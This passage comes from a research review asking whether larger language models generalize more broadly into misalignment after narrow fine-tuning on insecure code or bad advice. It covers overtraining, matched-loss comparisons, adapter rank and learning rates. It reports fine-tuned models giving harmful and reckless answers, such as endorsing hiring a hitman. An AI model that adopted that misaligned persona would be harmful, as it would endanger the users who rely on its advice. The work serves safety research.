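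The delay also disappeared. Eleven models had their last safe checkpoint between step 1 and step 4, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had none. The researchers measured progress in these runs by training loss, not by a task score, and at the safe checkpoint the models had completed on average 38.6% of their eventual fall in loss. The highest figure was 72.4%, so no model could keep 90% of its progress and avoid misalignment. The 38.6% is not directly comparable with the 93% for code, because loss can fall quickly as a model learns the style and length of the answers, before it has learned much about their content. But misalignment within the first few steps of a run of about 40 can't be a result of overtraining.

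Yet size mattered more here than for insecure code, with a correlation of 0.90 (p < 0.001) between parameter count and the gap. Models of every size passed their last safe checkpoint at almost the same time, at step 3 for both the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and DeepSeek-V3.1. All the models spent nearly the whole run past that point, and the larger ones still ended up more misaligned. If the extra steps after the safe checkpoint were the only reason for the size trend, the trend should have been weak in these runs.

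Faster learning could still explain some of the difference between model sizes. A large model may move further in each of the remaining 40 steps, and loss progress doesn't measure this because it is relative to each model's own final loss. The test also overlaps with the training data. Several of the 240 sentences concern harm and human safety, and a model trained to be reckless with patients will answer those badly. A larger model that learned the reckless advice more thoroughly would have a larger gap even without generalizing more broadly.

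TruthfulQA is less similar to the medical data, so it tests breadth better. Seven of the 12 models became less truthful on it, usually late in training, and the correlation with size was 0.72 (p = 0.009). This is weaker than 0.90 but still substantial, and close to the 0.67 for insecure code.

Small models can also become very misaligned within a single epoch. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice. After one epoch, it gave misaligned answers 40% of the time on prompts unrelated to finance, up from 0% before training. The same model had gaps of only 0.22 and 0.18 after training on a similar number of insecure code examples. The two results are not directly comparable, because the *BLOCK-EM* prompts were more provocative than Schreiber and Goldstein's neutral sentences. Even so, it is hard to argue that an 8-billion-parameter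 model lacks the capacity for broad misalignment or needs a longer run to reach it. A better explanation for the small gaps is that the model generalizes less broadly from insecure code than from bad advice.

### Does a longer run let smaller models catch up?

If small models only learn more slowly, more training should close the gap with larger ones. Betley and colleagues ran a relevant experiment, although they designed it to test whether emergent misalignment resembles grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training data and only much later learns the general rule behind it. To find out, they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code for more than the single epoch they normally used, with five random seeds.

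Betley and colleagues tracked misalignment with multiple-choice questions. One asks what to do about an unwanted husband and offers talking to him or hiring a hitman. They recorded the log-probability that the model gave to the harmful option. This log-probability rose during the first epoch and then levelled off. Removing weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small and usually encourages grokking, hardly changed the curve. They concluded that emergent misalignment is a different phenomenon from grokking.

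The plateau is evidence against the idea that smaller models would catch up with more training. If overtraining kept adding misalignment, the second and third epochs should have added a lot, because the model was repeating examples it had already seen. Instead, this 32-billion-parameter model seems to have its own ceiling on misalignment. A larger model would then differ in how high its ceiling is, and longer training would not remove that difference.

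This evidence comes from only one model at one size, though, so it can't show that ceilings rise with size. A log-probability can't go above zero, so the measure may level off while the model's free-form answers are still getting worse. The plateau is also consistent with Schreiber and Goldstein's checkpoints, which all fall within the first epoch, because misalignment could appear late in that epoch and stop growing soon after. A direct test would train a 4- or 8-billion-parameter model on insecure code for several epochs and measure the same gap after each one.

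The two groups disagree about stopping early. Betley and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 10 steps during the first epoch. The model's coding skill began to change before step 40, when misalignment first became visible, and continued to improve afterwards. They therefore doubted that stopping early would be a good remedy, because it would lose some of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein found that most of the skill was already there.

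Part of the disagreement may come from batch size. Betley and colleagues trained on roughly 20 examples per step, while Schreiber and Goldstein used 128. Step 40 in the first experiment therefore came after about 800 examples, and DeepSeek-V3.1's last safe checkpoint, at step 8, came after 1,024. Measured in examples, misalignment appeared no later in a 32-billion-parameter model than in one with 671 billion. The comparison is rough, because the two groups used different tests and many small batches are not equivalent to a few large ones, but it gives no sign that the larger model became misaligned sooner.

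Longer training can bring out misalignment that has been suppressed in a small model. Ustaomeroglu and Qu added a penalty that discouraged their 8-billion-parameter model from strengthening 20 internal features linked to misalignment. After one epoch, a strong penalty had cut the misaligned share from 40% to 2.8%. With more epochs, misalignment gradually came back, and their tests suggest it did so through other internal routes. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, so this doesn't show that a small model unaffected by ordinary fine-tuning would become misaligned with more training.

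### Which models overtrain sooner?

The argument so far assumes that larger models overtrain first. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found the reverse in one comparison. They work at the AI company Baseten and fine-tuned models on four customers' tasks, such as answering support requests, with 5,000 examples each. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B for 1, 2, 4 and 8 epochs, with a separate run and learning-rate schedule for each length, and added Qwen3-1.7B as a smaller model.

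Validation loss is the loss on examples from the same task that the model has not trained on. When it rises, the model is fitting details of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones. In every 8-billion-parameter run, validation loss was lowest after about two epochs and then climbed, and on the harder tasks it had risen by 40% to 120% by the eighth epoch. It rose faster in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that a smaller model runs out of useful things to learn from a small dataset sooner. If that holds in general, training both models for the same number of steps would overtrain the small one more, and the fixed recipe would understate the effect of size.

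Other experiments suggest the opposite. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) trained adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and measured perplexity, a version of the loss on a different scale, on test examples. The larger models did better early in training but substantially worse when trained too long. They also did best at lower learning rates, so a rate that suited the small models may have been too high for the large ones. The two studies cover different tasks and narrow ranges of size, all far below the 200 billion parameters where Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment, so neither justifies a general rule that large models overtrain first.

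Validation loss is also a poor guide to the effects of overtraining. In the runs by O'Neill and colleagues, the models' scores on the customer tasks they were trained on held steady or improved through all eight epochs, while validation loss rose. But scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows simple checkable instructions, fell with more epochs in about half the cases. Qwen3-8B scored 0.78 before fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning, which changes all of the model's weights, on the support task, it scored 0.73 at two epochs and 0.34 at eight. Training on one customer's task also lowered scores on the other three customers' tasks by 0.05 to 0.44.

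None of these tasks was harmful, and the researchers did not measure misalignment. But the erosion is an effect of narrow training on unrelated behaviour, and it did not level off after one epoch, whereas misalignment in the 32-billion-parameter model did. A run long enough to show one kind of off-task change in full may therefore be too short for another.

Part of that erosion came from the learning rate rather than repetition. When O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight epochs without lowering the learning rate towards the end, the validation loss was about the same (0.13 against 0.14), but the IFEval score fell to 0.15 instead of 0.39. Two runs with the same number of steps and almost the same loss can thus change the rest of the model by very different amounts. The researchers note that this was a single run.

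It is also unclear whether faster learning leads to broader generalization. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) includes a test on the Pythia models, an open family with many closely spaced sizes. The test continued the models' pretraining on new material and measured how quickly each model memorized it and how well the model extended what it had learned to related categories in a taxonomy. Larger models memorized faster, but over the first 1,000 steps they were slower to generalize correctly, on average over three random seeds.

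In the Pythia models, the fastest learners generalized least at an equal number of steps, so faster learning can't be assumed to make larger models generalize more broadly, as the faster-learning explanation requires. However, this result comes from continued pretraining on harmless facts, and memorizing facts about categories is different from learning to write insecure code.

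## Does equal training loss make models of different sizes comparable?

If larger models generalize more broadly only because they fit the training data sooner, models of different sizes should generalize equally broadly at equal training loss. Researchers can attribute any remaining difference to size only if the models are otherwise the same.

### How to match models on training loss

The researcher trains every model on the same data and saves checkpoints, more often early in the run, when the loss falls fastest. At each checkpoint, the researcher measures the loss on a fixed set of training examples and the share of misaligned answers on a broad test. The researcher then plots the misaligned share against the loss, with one curve for each model, and compares the curves at a loss that every model reached. If a model has no checkpoint at exactly that loss, the researcher can estimate its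 share from the two nearest checkpoints.

In an invented example, a large and a small model go through the same 40 training steps, and the small model's answers come out in one of two ways, case A or case B.

| Step | Large model: loss | Large model: misaligned | Small model: loss | Small model: misaligned, case A | Small model: misaligned, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 2% | 1.2 | 0% | 0% |
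| 20 | 0.8 | 6% | 1.0 | 2% | 1% |
| 30 | 0.6 | 14% | 0.8 | 6% | 2% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 20% | 0.6 | 14% | 4% |

At step 40, the large model gives more misaligned answers in both cases. In case A, the difference disappears at equal loss, with both models giving 14% misaligned answers at a loss of 0.6. The large model reaches that loss at step 30 and the small one at step 40, so size matters here only because the large model fits the data sooner. In case B, the large model gives 14% misaligned answers at a loss of 0.6 and the small one gives 4%. Of the 16-point difference at step 40, 6 points come from the large model's lower loss and 10 remain at equal loss.

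When models are matched on training loss, the large model's checkpoint usually comes from earlier in its run. Matching therefore resembles stopping the large model early, which Schreiber and Goldstein recommend as a way to avoid misalignment. If misalignment appears only late in training, a comparison at a high loss could find none in either model and miss a difference that appears later. Comparing misalignment over the whole range of losses that the models share is safer.

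Training loss fluctuates because some batches are harder than others, so a model can reach the target loss for a single step by chance. *NoiseRater* (2026), a paper on training image generators, matches larger models to a smaller model's loss. To avoid chance matches, it averages the loss over a moving window of 500 logged values and requires a match to be stable over 1,000 logged steps.

Models from different families also divide text into tokens differently. *Neurograf v1* (Rotaru, 2026), which describes a family of Romanian language models, reports that four tokenizers designed mainly for English needed 1.22 to 1.57 times as many tokens as the Romanian one for the same web text. These differences affect the loss because it is an average per token. Suppose two models give a whole answer the same probability, with a total penalty of 12. If one divides the answer into 10 tokens and the other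 into 15, their losses are 1.2 and 0.8. Across families, the total penalty per answer is a better basis for matching than the loss per token.

### Does loss predict misalignment within one model?

Matching models on loss is useful only if loss is a good guide to misalignment. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 on several narrow datasets, including insecure code, bad medical advice and risky financial advice. In most cases, misalignment rose as the training loss fell, with each halving of the loss adding roughly the same amount.

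They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with 29 schedules for changing the learning rate during a run, looking for one that fit the data without causing misalignment. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. No run combined a similar or lower loss with clearly better alignment.

Some runs appeared to be exceptions, with both a lower loss and a better alignment score than another run, but these differences shrank as the test got longer. On a set of questions about harmful behaviour, the largest such difference in score was 14.4 points out of 100 with 24 questions, 9.1 with 50, 4.1 with 100 and 1.5 with all 320. Most of the difference on the short tests was therefore noise, even though the model answered every question 100 times. Comparisons between model sizes would be subject to the same noise. On Betley and colleagues'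 original questions, of which Zhang and colleagues used 24, the largest difference was 16 to 17 points, so a ten-point gap between a large and a small model at equal loss would mean little on that test.

The result supports using loss as a control within one model, with some limits. Across the schedules, the correlation between loss and alignment was 0.84 on the 320 questions about harm but only 0.51 on 200 everyday questions, where loss accounts for about a quarter of the variance in alignment. Cyclic schedules with the same learning rate also produced nearly identical loss curves, so many of the 29 runs may have been near repeats. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the runs may all have arrived at the same solution.

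They did not test the effect of model size. They plotted the Qwen models and Phi-4 separately, and all 29 schedules used the same model. Loss and misalignment were tightly related in one 32-billion-parameter model, but an 8-billion-parameter model might not follow the same curve.

### Equal steps give unequal loss

Rotaru's Romanian models show how much loss can differ between models when only their size differs. Rotaru pretrained models with 1.5, 3.2 and 6 billion parameters on the same 131 billion tokens, so pretraining text is not a confound. All three were then fine-tuned on Romanian instructions and conversations for 5,333 steps, using the same batches of 64 examples in the same order. Subtracting one model's loss from another's on the same batch therefore removes most of the noise caused by differences in batch difficulty.

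| Comparison | Loss advantage of the larger model near step 500 | Loss advantage near step 5,300 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 billion over 1.5 billion parameters | about 0.09 | about 0.145 |
| 6 billion over 1.5 billion parameters | about 0.15 | about 0.21 |

A loss advantage of 0.21 means the 6-billion-parameter model gave the correct tokens about 23% more probability, on a geometric average. The gaps widened during training, and all three models' losses were still falling when the runs ended. If breadth depends on loss, a fixed-recipe comparison of these models would therefore favour the larger ones, and more so after a longer run.

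This has limited relevance to narrow fine-tuning because the training data covered a wide range of tasks, and the batch size and learning rate were chosen in trials on the 1.5-billion-parameter model alone. The models also saw each example about 1.9 times, so the late gap may partly reflect better memorization of examples from the first pass. Rotaru did not measure memorization or how broadly the models generalized.

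### Should researchers match the final loss or the fall in loss?

Larger models usually start fine-tuning with a lower loss because they already predict the training answers better. A researcher could therefore match models on the loss they reach or on how far the loss has fallen, and the two choices can lead to different conclusions.

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned models to predict people's choices in 160 psychology experiments and measured the loss on held-out participants. Qwen3-0.6B's loss fell by 0.203, from 0.731 to 0.528, while Qwen3-14B's fell by only 0.138, from 0.647 to 0.509. The final losses are close, so a researcher who matches the models on loss could compare them near the end of training. To match them on the reduction in loss, the researcher would have to stop the small model at 0.593, well before it had finished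 learning.

It makes sense to match models on final loss if the breadth of generalization depends on how well they have learned the narrow task, or on the drop in loss if it depends on how much fine-tuning has changed them. Neither measures that change directly, because a model can change a lot internally while its loss barely moves. For misalignment, matching final loss may understate the effect of size, since a larger model needs to change less to reach the same loss.

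Oh and Gobet also show that models with similar training loss still need to be compared with their own baselines from before fine-tuning. Across eight Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the final losses on familiar experiments ranged only from 0.509 to 0.537. On 18 experiments that were not in the training data, they ranged from 0.788 to 1.033. Larger models did better on these unseen experiments, but their advantage existed before fine-tuning, which slightly narrowed it. A tenfold larger Qwen3 model had a loss 0.118 lower before fine-tuning and 0.104 lower afterwards. For Llama 3, the difference went from 0.204 to 0.172.

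The insecure-secure gap avoids part of this problem because its baseline is a model of the same size. A matched-loss comparison of misalignment should first subtract a baseline like this at each size.

### Different routes to the same loss

Two models can also reach the same loss through different training and then behave differently on other inputs, as did the two runs of Qwen3-8B that O'Neill and colleagues trained with different learning-rate schedules.

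Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, separate two parts of how a model reaches a given training loss. They pretrained small models from scratch on a mixture of 80% target text, which they repeated, and 20% generic text, which they did not need to repeat. More repetitions meant a longer run, and each run's schedule gradually lowered the learning rate until the planned end of that run.

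Let $\ell(x; R)$ be the loss after $x$ repetitions in a run planned to last $R$ repetitions. The difference between the final losses of a longer run, with $b$ repetitions, and a shorter one, with $a$, splits exactly into two parts:

$$\ell(b;b)-\ell(a;a)=\big[\ell(a;b)-\ell(a;a)\big]+\big[\ell(b;b)-\ell(a;b)\big]$$

The first bracket compares the two runs after the same number of repetitions, when only their schedules differ. The second measures how the longer run's loss changes with further training. For a 50-million-parameter model trained on mathematics and code, the loss on held-out target text was 0.795 after 8 repetitions and 0.788 after 16. These are almost equal because the longer run's schedule lowered the loss by 0.034 and the extra training raised it by 0.027. On held-out generic text, the longer run's loss was lower by 0.395.

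The size of that last difference doesn't carry over to narrow fine-tuning, because the longer run also saw twice as much generic text. But in a control experiment, all models trained on the same number of tokens with the same schedule. Two of them, with about 8 and 16 repetitions, both had a target loss of 0.748, but their losses on generic text were 3.835 and 3.904. Even with equal training length, a model's loss on the target text did not determine its loss on generic text.

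The schedule effect applies to matched-loss comparisons. When a large model's mid-run checkpoint is matched to a small model's final one, the large model's learning rate is still high, while the small model's has almost finished falling. Wang and Kanamori show that the same amount of training can produce different models under these conditions. One remedy is to train each size in several complete runs of different lengths and match the final checkpoints by loss, although this takes more compute than saving checkpoints from one run.

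### Does a small model reach the same loss by memorizing?

A small model that can't learn the general rule behind the training data might still reach the same loss as a large one by memorizing individual answers, in which case we would expect it to generalize less.

*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the mechanism with invented job applications. The models had to produce a number for each applicant, and six details in the application determined that number by a rule the text never stated. The rule ranged from a small lookup table to a complicated formula. When it was easy, the models learned it within a few epochs and had memorized almost nothing by the time validation loss was lowest. When it was too hard, they lowered the loss by linking each number to the applicant's name and identifier. The researchers confirmed this by removing the application from the prompt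 and measuring how strongly the models still favoured the right number.

This experiment varied the difficulty of the rule, and the same could happen when the rule stays the same and the model gets smaller. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect of size among models with 70 million to about 1 billion parameters when they stopped training each one at its lowest validation loss. With longer training, larger models memorized more on a medical task. A higher learning rate also led to more memorization at the same training loss, and they caution that any claim about size depends on the learning rate and the stopping rule.

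Evidence from much larger models also suggests that the larger model may be the one that memorizes. *Democratizing AI* (2025) trained models on articles for several epochs and checked whether they could reproduce the last 50 tokens exactly. Small models rarely did, while a 70-billion-parameter model memorized whole documents after training on them once. Wang and Kanamori's results on medical research text are consistent with this. Held-out loss was lowest after 48 repetitions for a 35-million-parameter model but after only 8 for one with 520 million. They caution that memorization may not be the cause.

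Models with equal training loss can therefore differ in how much they have memorized, and either the larger or the smaller model may have memorized more. Matching models on validation loss instead helps, but validation loss is an average and can miss the memorization of a few unusual examples. *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the most heavily memorized examples can appear early in training, before the average loss becomes very low.

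### Comparisons of several sizes at equal fit

Researchers have debated for several years whether equal pretraining loss makes models comparable. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) compared small and large models with equal pretraining loss on three kinds of generated text. It measured how much useful information a simple classifier could extract from each model's internal representations. The larger models did better on all three, by 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0%.

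*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion for question answering and common sense. Most results for Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, fell on one curve when plotted against pretraining loss. But at losses above 1.8, the largest model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. The paper suggests that smoothing in the published curves might explain this. Another possible reason is that a larger model reaches a given loss after training on less text, and so has learned fewer facts.

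*LLMs on the Line* (2025) supports the second view, but only for models with the same pretraining data. It found that when such models reach similar losses on that data, they also have similar losses on many other tasks. Most comparisons of emergent misalignment include models from different developers, whose pretraining data differ, so this finding doesn't apply to those comparisons.

Matching at one loss value also discards most of the checkpoints. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, use all of them by fitting a curve that predicts a model's score on an unfamiliar test from its score on the task it trained on, then measuring how far each checkpoint lies above or below the curve. To study size, a researcher could fit a single curve to the checkpoints of all the models and see whether those of the larger models tend to lie above it.

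Boglioni and colleagues instead fitted separate curves for each model, because they considered size and performance on the training task strong confounders. They fine-tuned models with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and tested them on seven other datasets. A checkpoint that did better than expected on one test often did worse than expected on another, and the pattern varied between models with no clear trend by size. A study of size that uses only one test of breadth could therefore reach a conclusion that another test would reverse.

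In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing misalignment across models that fit their training data equally well, although they match on behaviour instead of loss. They trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports. For each run, they measured the share of unsafe answers in the training domain and in others, such as cooking and home repairs.

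They converted each share to a probit, which is the number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve that corresponds to that share. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. On this scale, the results for all five models fell close to a single line for each pair of domains:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{training}})$$

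Here $p_{\text{training}}$ and $p_{\text{other}}$ are the unsafe shares in the training domain and the other domain, $\Phi^{-1}$ converts shares to probits, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the line's intercept and slope. For medicine and home repairs, the line accounted for 97% of the variance. Changing the learning rate, the number of epochs or the amount of data mostly moved a model along the same line. If this also held for much larger models, differences in breadth between sizes would come from how strongly each model learned the unsafe behaviour in its training domain.

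The models cover too narrow a range of sizes to establish that. Four have 7 or 8 billion parameters and one has 14 billion, all far below the sizes at which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from insecure code. The shared line also predicted a model less reliably when the researchers had left that model out of the fit. For unsafe advice, the line then explained a median of 67% of the variance. OLMo-3-7B was a clear exception in one pair of domains, sports and medicine, with a slope of 0.16 compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

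The slope also depends on which layers are trained. The slope between medicine and home repairs was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues updated only the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. Two models can therefore give equally unsafe medical advice but differ in how unsafe their advice is in other domains. The models in the experiment have between 28 and 64 layers, and for several pairs of domains the slope depended on relative depth. Training the same-numbered layers in a shallow and a deep model could thus produce a difference in breadth that is not caused by parameter count.

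## Do the same adapter rank and learning rate mean the same thing at every size?

Mukherjee and colleagues showed that training the same-numbered layers can have different effects in a shallow and a deep model. Adapter rank and learning rate raise a similar problem. Schreiber and Goldstein gave every open model a rank-32 adapter, but an adapter of that rank is a much larger part of a small model than of a large one, so holding rank constant did not hold the adapter's relative size constant. They chose the learning rate separately for each model, so it may also vary with model size in their trend.

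### What a fixed rank does as models grow

The hidden size, or width, of a model is the number of values it uses to represent each token between layers. A square weight matrix in a model of width $d$ has $d^2$ entries. A rank-$r$ adapter for it consists of one matrix with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and another with $r$ rows and $d$ columns, which makes $2dr$ entries. The adapter's share of the original matrix is

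$$\frac{2dr}{d^2}=\frac{2r}{d}$$

At rank 32, an adapter for a matrix of width 1,024 has 65,536 entries, which is 6.25% of the number in the matrix. At a width of 8,192, the adapter has 524,288 entries, or 0.78%. The share falls because the adapter has eight times as many entries, while the matrix has 64 times as many.

O'Neill and colleagues counted the shares for whole models. A rank-64 adapter came to 12.6% of the parameters of Qwen3-0.6B and 3.1% of those of Qwen3-32B. (The paper gives both 6.5% and 4.4% for Qwen3-4B, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures.)

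A smaller share did not make the adapter worse at learning the task. O'Neill and colleagues also trained the same models with full fine-tuning, and the adapters typically achieved 98% of its improvement in validation loss. The gap in loss between the two methods shrank from 0.008 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.003 for the 32-billion-parameter model, where the adapter's share was smallest.

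A rank-32 adapter is also probably large enough for the insecure-code data. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* gives a rough rule that an adapter works well if it has at least as many parameters as the training answers have tokens. A rank-32 adapter for Qwen3-4B, the smallest model in Schreiber and Goldstein's comparison, has 66 million parameters. The answers in their 5,400 code examples would have to average more than 12,000 tokens to exceed that. When O'Neill and colleagues varied the rank from 8 to 128 on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the loss at rank 32 was within 0.003 of the loss at rank 64 for both sizes, and going from rank 64 to 128 changed it by less than 0.001. If rank affects breadth in these experiments, it probably does so by changing which solution the model learns, not by limiting how much it can learn.

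In mixture-of-experts models, each expert has its own, smaller matrices, so an adapter of fixed rank takes up a larger share of them. O'Neill and colleagues put a rank-64 adapter on every expert, which amounted to 8.4% of the parameters of Qwen3-30B-A3B and 11.2% of those of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared with 3.1% for the dense Qwen3-32B. Thinking Machines instead divided the rank by the number of active experts, which would turn rank 32 into rank 4 for each Qwen3 expert. Schreiber and Goldstein describe their setting as rank 32 on all attention and feed-forward layers, which could mean either the full rank on each expert or a divided rank. Both open models that became consistently misaligned in their experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, are mixture-of-experts models. The models at the top of the trend may therefore have had proportionally larger adapters than some of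 the dense models below them.

### What the scaling factor does

The scaling factor in the adapter formula, usually $\alpha/r$, changes the size of each training step. Adam, the most common rule for turning gradients into updates, moves every entry of a matrix by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. $B$ starts at zero, so the first change to the model's weights is the scaling factor times the change in $B$ times $A$. Doubling $\alpha$ therefore doubles this first change, just as doubling the learning rate for $B$ would.

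Dividing by $r$ keeps the first step the same size at every rank. $BA$ is a sum of $r$ terms, each the product of a column of $B$ and the matching row of $A$. Thinking Machines show that the first training step is expected to change each term equally, whatever the rank, and dividing by $r$ turns the sum into an average. In their experiments, the early learning curves for different ranks were so similar that the researchers suspected a bug. Between rank 4 and rank 512, the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of 2.

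Rank-stabilised LoRA divides $\alpha$ by $\sqrt{r}$ instead, so the first step grows with rank. With $\alpha = 64$ and rank 32, the usual scaling factor is 2 and the rank-stabilised factor is 11.3. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, used the rank-stabilised version and report that Betley and colleagues did too when they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Schreiber and Goldstein copied Betley and colleagues' rank and $\alpha$ but do not state which divisor they used, so their scaling factor could be the same or almost six times smaller.

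The same learning rate can thus mean different things in two papers. Drake and Eberstadt trained their adapters at a rate of 0.00001, while Thinking Machines' formula gives about 0.00047 for a Qwen model of the same width, which is 47 times higher. But Thinking Machines set $\alpha$ to 32 in its experiments, which makes the factor 1 at rank 32. Multiplying each rate by its factor reduces the difference to about fourfold.

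### Could a low rank make generalization broader?

A higher rank might broaden generalization because it gives training more ways to change the model. But a low rank might also broaden it, because an adapter with few directions may be unable to learn something specific to the narrow task. Training may then strengthen a general pattern that the model already has, such as the "toxic persona" feature.

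The second possibility fits *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo and colleagues, ICLR 2026), which, according to Drake and Eberstadt, argues that broad misalignment is the solution with the lower loss. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that research on the mechanism found that harmful fine-tuning moves a model more easily towards general misalignment than towards misbehaviour in one domain only. This may be because a model that gives harmful advice only about medicine has to learn both the harmful behaviour and when to use it, while a generally harmful model needs only the behaviour.

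If broad misalignment takes less adapter capacity to represent than a narrow solution, a tight limit on rank should favour it. A fixed rank is smaller relative to a larger model, so the limit might be tighter there. Larger models would then generalize more broadly because of the adapter, not because of their size.

To test how rank affects misalignment, Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on Betley and colleagues' insecure code, using adapters of rank 1, 8, 32 and 64. They then asked the models the eight original questions and collected 800 answers at each rank.

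| Adapter rank | Qwen2.5-32B: misaligned share of all answers | Qwen2.5-32B: misaligned share of coherent prose answers | Qwen2.5-7B and 14B: misaligned share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | about 2% or less |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | about 2% or less |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | about 2% or less |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | about 2% or less |

The effect of size depends on the rank. At rank 1, the 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers at least five times as often as the smaller ones, but at rank 64 it did so no more often than they did. Testing only rank 64 would therefore show no size trend in these models. Betley and colleagues used rank 32, as did Schreiber and Goldstein, which falls between the two.

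But the share $2r/d$ does not explain why the 32-billion-parameter model differs from the others. A rank-1 adapter is a far smaller share of the 7-billion-parameter model than a rank-32 adapter is of the 32-billion one, but the smaller model was less misaligned. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B also have the same width, so an adapter of a given rank is the same share of their square matrices. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the smaller models either lack or do not use the internal directions that a low-rank adapter uses to bring out the persona. This would be a real effect of size that appears only at low rank.

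The 32-billion-parameter model increasingly answered in code as the rank rose. At rank 64 only about 12% of its answers, roughly 100, were prose, so the 3.1% in the table rests on a handful of cases. A separate rank-32 experiment on the same model gave 3.4% misaligned answers instead of 5.1%, which shows how much the figures can vary. Step size is unlikely to explain the decline in misalignment, because under rank-stabilised scaling the steps grow with rank at a fixed learning rate, and larger steps would more plausibly increase misalignment than reduce it.

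### Adapters and full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning on the same insecure code produced almost no broad misalignment in the 32-billion-parameter model: 0.3% of answers were misaligned, compared with 3.4% for the rank-32 adapter. Drake and Eberstadt repeated both kinds of training with four random seeds, and the misalignment rate after full fine-tuning was near zero each time. It also stayed low when they varied the learning rate and trained for up to three epochs.

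Full fine-tuning behaves differently from an adapter of very high rank. Drake and Eberstadt computed a "persona" direction as the difference between the model's average internal activity on misaligned and on aligned answers. They then measured how closely the change from fine-tuning matched this direction, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (same direction). The score fell from 0.17 at rank 1 to 0.05 at rank 64, and was −0.10 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on secure code gave a similar negative score, so the reversal is not specific to harmful data.

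*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that adapter training, unlike full fine-tuning, adds strong new directions, called "intruder dimensions", to the weight matrices. These cause the model to forget some of what it learned in pretraining, and shrinking them restores much of this knowledge with little loss of performance on the new task. The paper measured forgetting, not misalignment, but it shows that adapters can affect unrelated behaviour in ways that full fine-tuning does not.

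For bad medical advice, by contrast, full fine-tuning gave about 22% misaligned answers at 32 billion parameters and 24% at 7 billion, so size made almost no difference. Broad misalignment does not require a low rank when the training data is openly harmful. Schreiber and Goldstein found a strong size trend for medical advice with rank-32 adapters, but their models ranged up to 671 billion parameters and they used a different test, so both findings could be correct.

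Thinking Machines found that adapters and full fine-tuning reach the same loss on small and medium-sized datasets when the rank is high enough. The comparison in Qwen2.5-32B suggests that the two methods can still generalize very differently. A study that fully fine-tunes small models but uses adapters for large ones to save memory could therefore mistake an effect of the method for an effect of size.

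### Why the best learning rate shifts with width

A layer computes each of its outputs as a weighted sum of $d$ inputs. In full fine-tuning, Adam moves each of the $d$ weights by about $\eta$, the learning rate, in whichever direction lowers the loss. These changes add up instead of cancelling, so the output moves by about $\eta d$. At the same learning rate, the outputs of a model twice as wide therefore move twice as far in each step. To keep the movement constant across widths, the learning rate must be proportional to $1/d$.

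Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, work out the corresponding rule for adapters. Training first shifts each output of $A$ by about $\eta d$. The next update to $B$ multiplies this shift by about $\eta$, adds up the results over the adapter's $r$ directions and multiplies the sum by the scaling factor $s$. The layer's output therefore moves by about

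$$\Delta \approx s\, r\, d\, \eta^2$$

This stays constant if $\eta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s\,r\,d}$. With the usual factor $s = \alpha/r$, the rank cancels out and the best rate falls as $1/\sqrt{d}$. With $s$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{r}$, the best rate also falls slowly with rank, as $r^{-1/4}$. For a model eight times wider, the predicted best rate is 2.8 times lower for adapters and 8 times lower for full fine-tuning.

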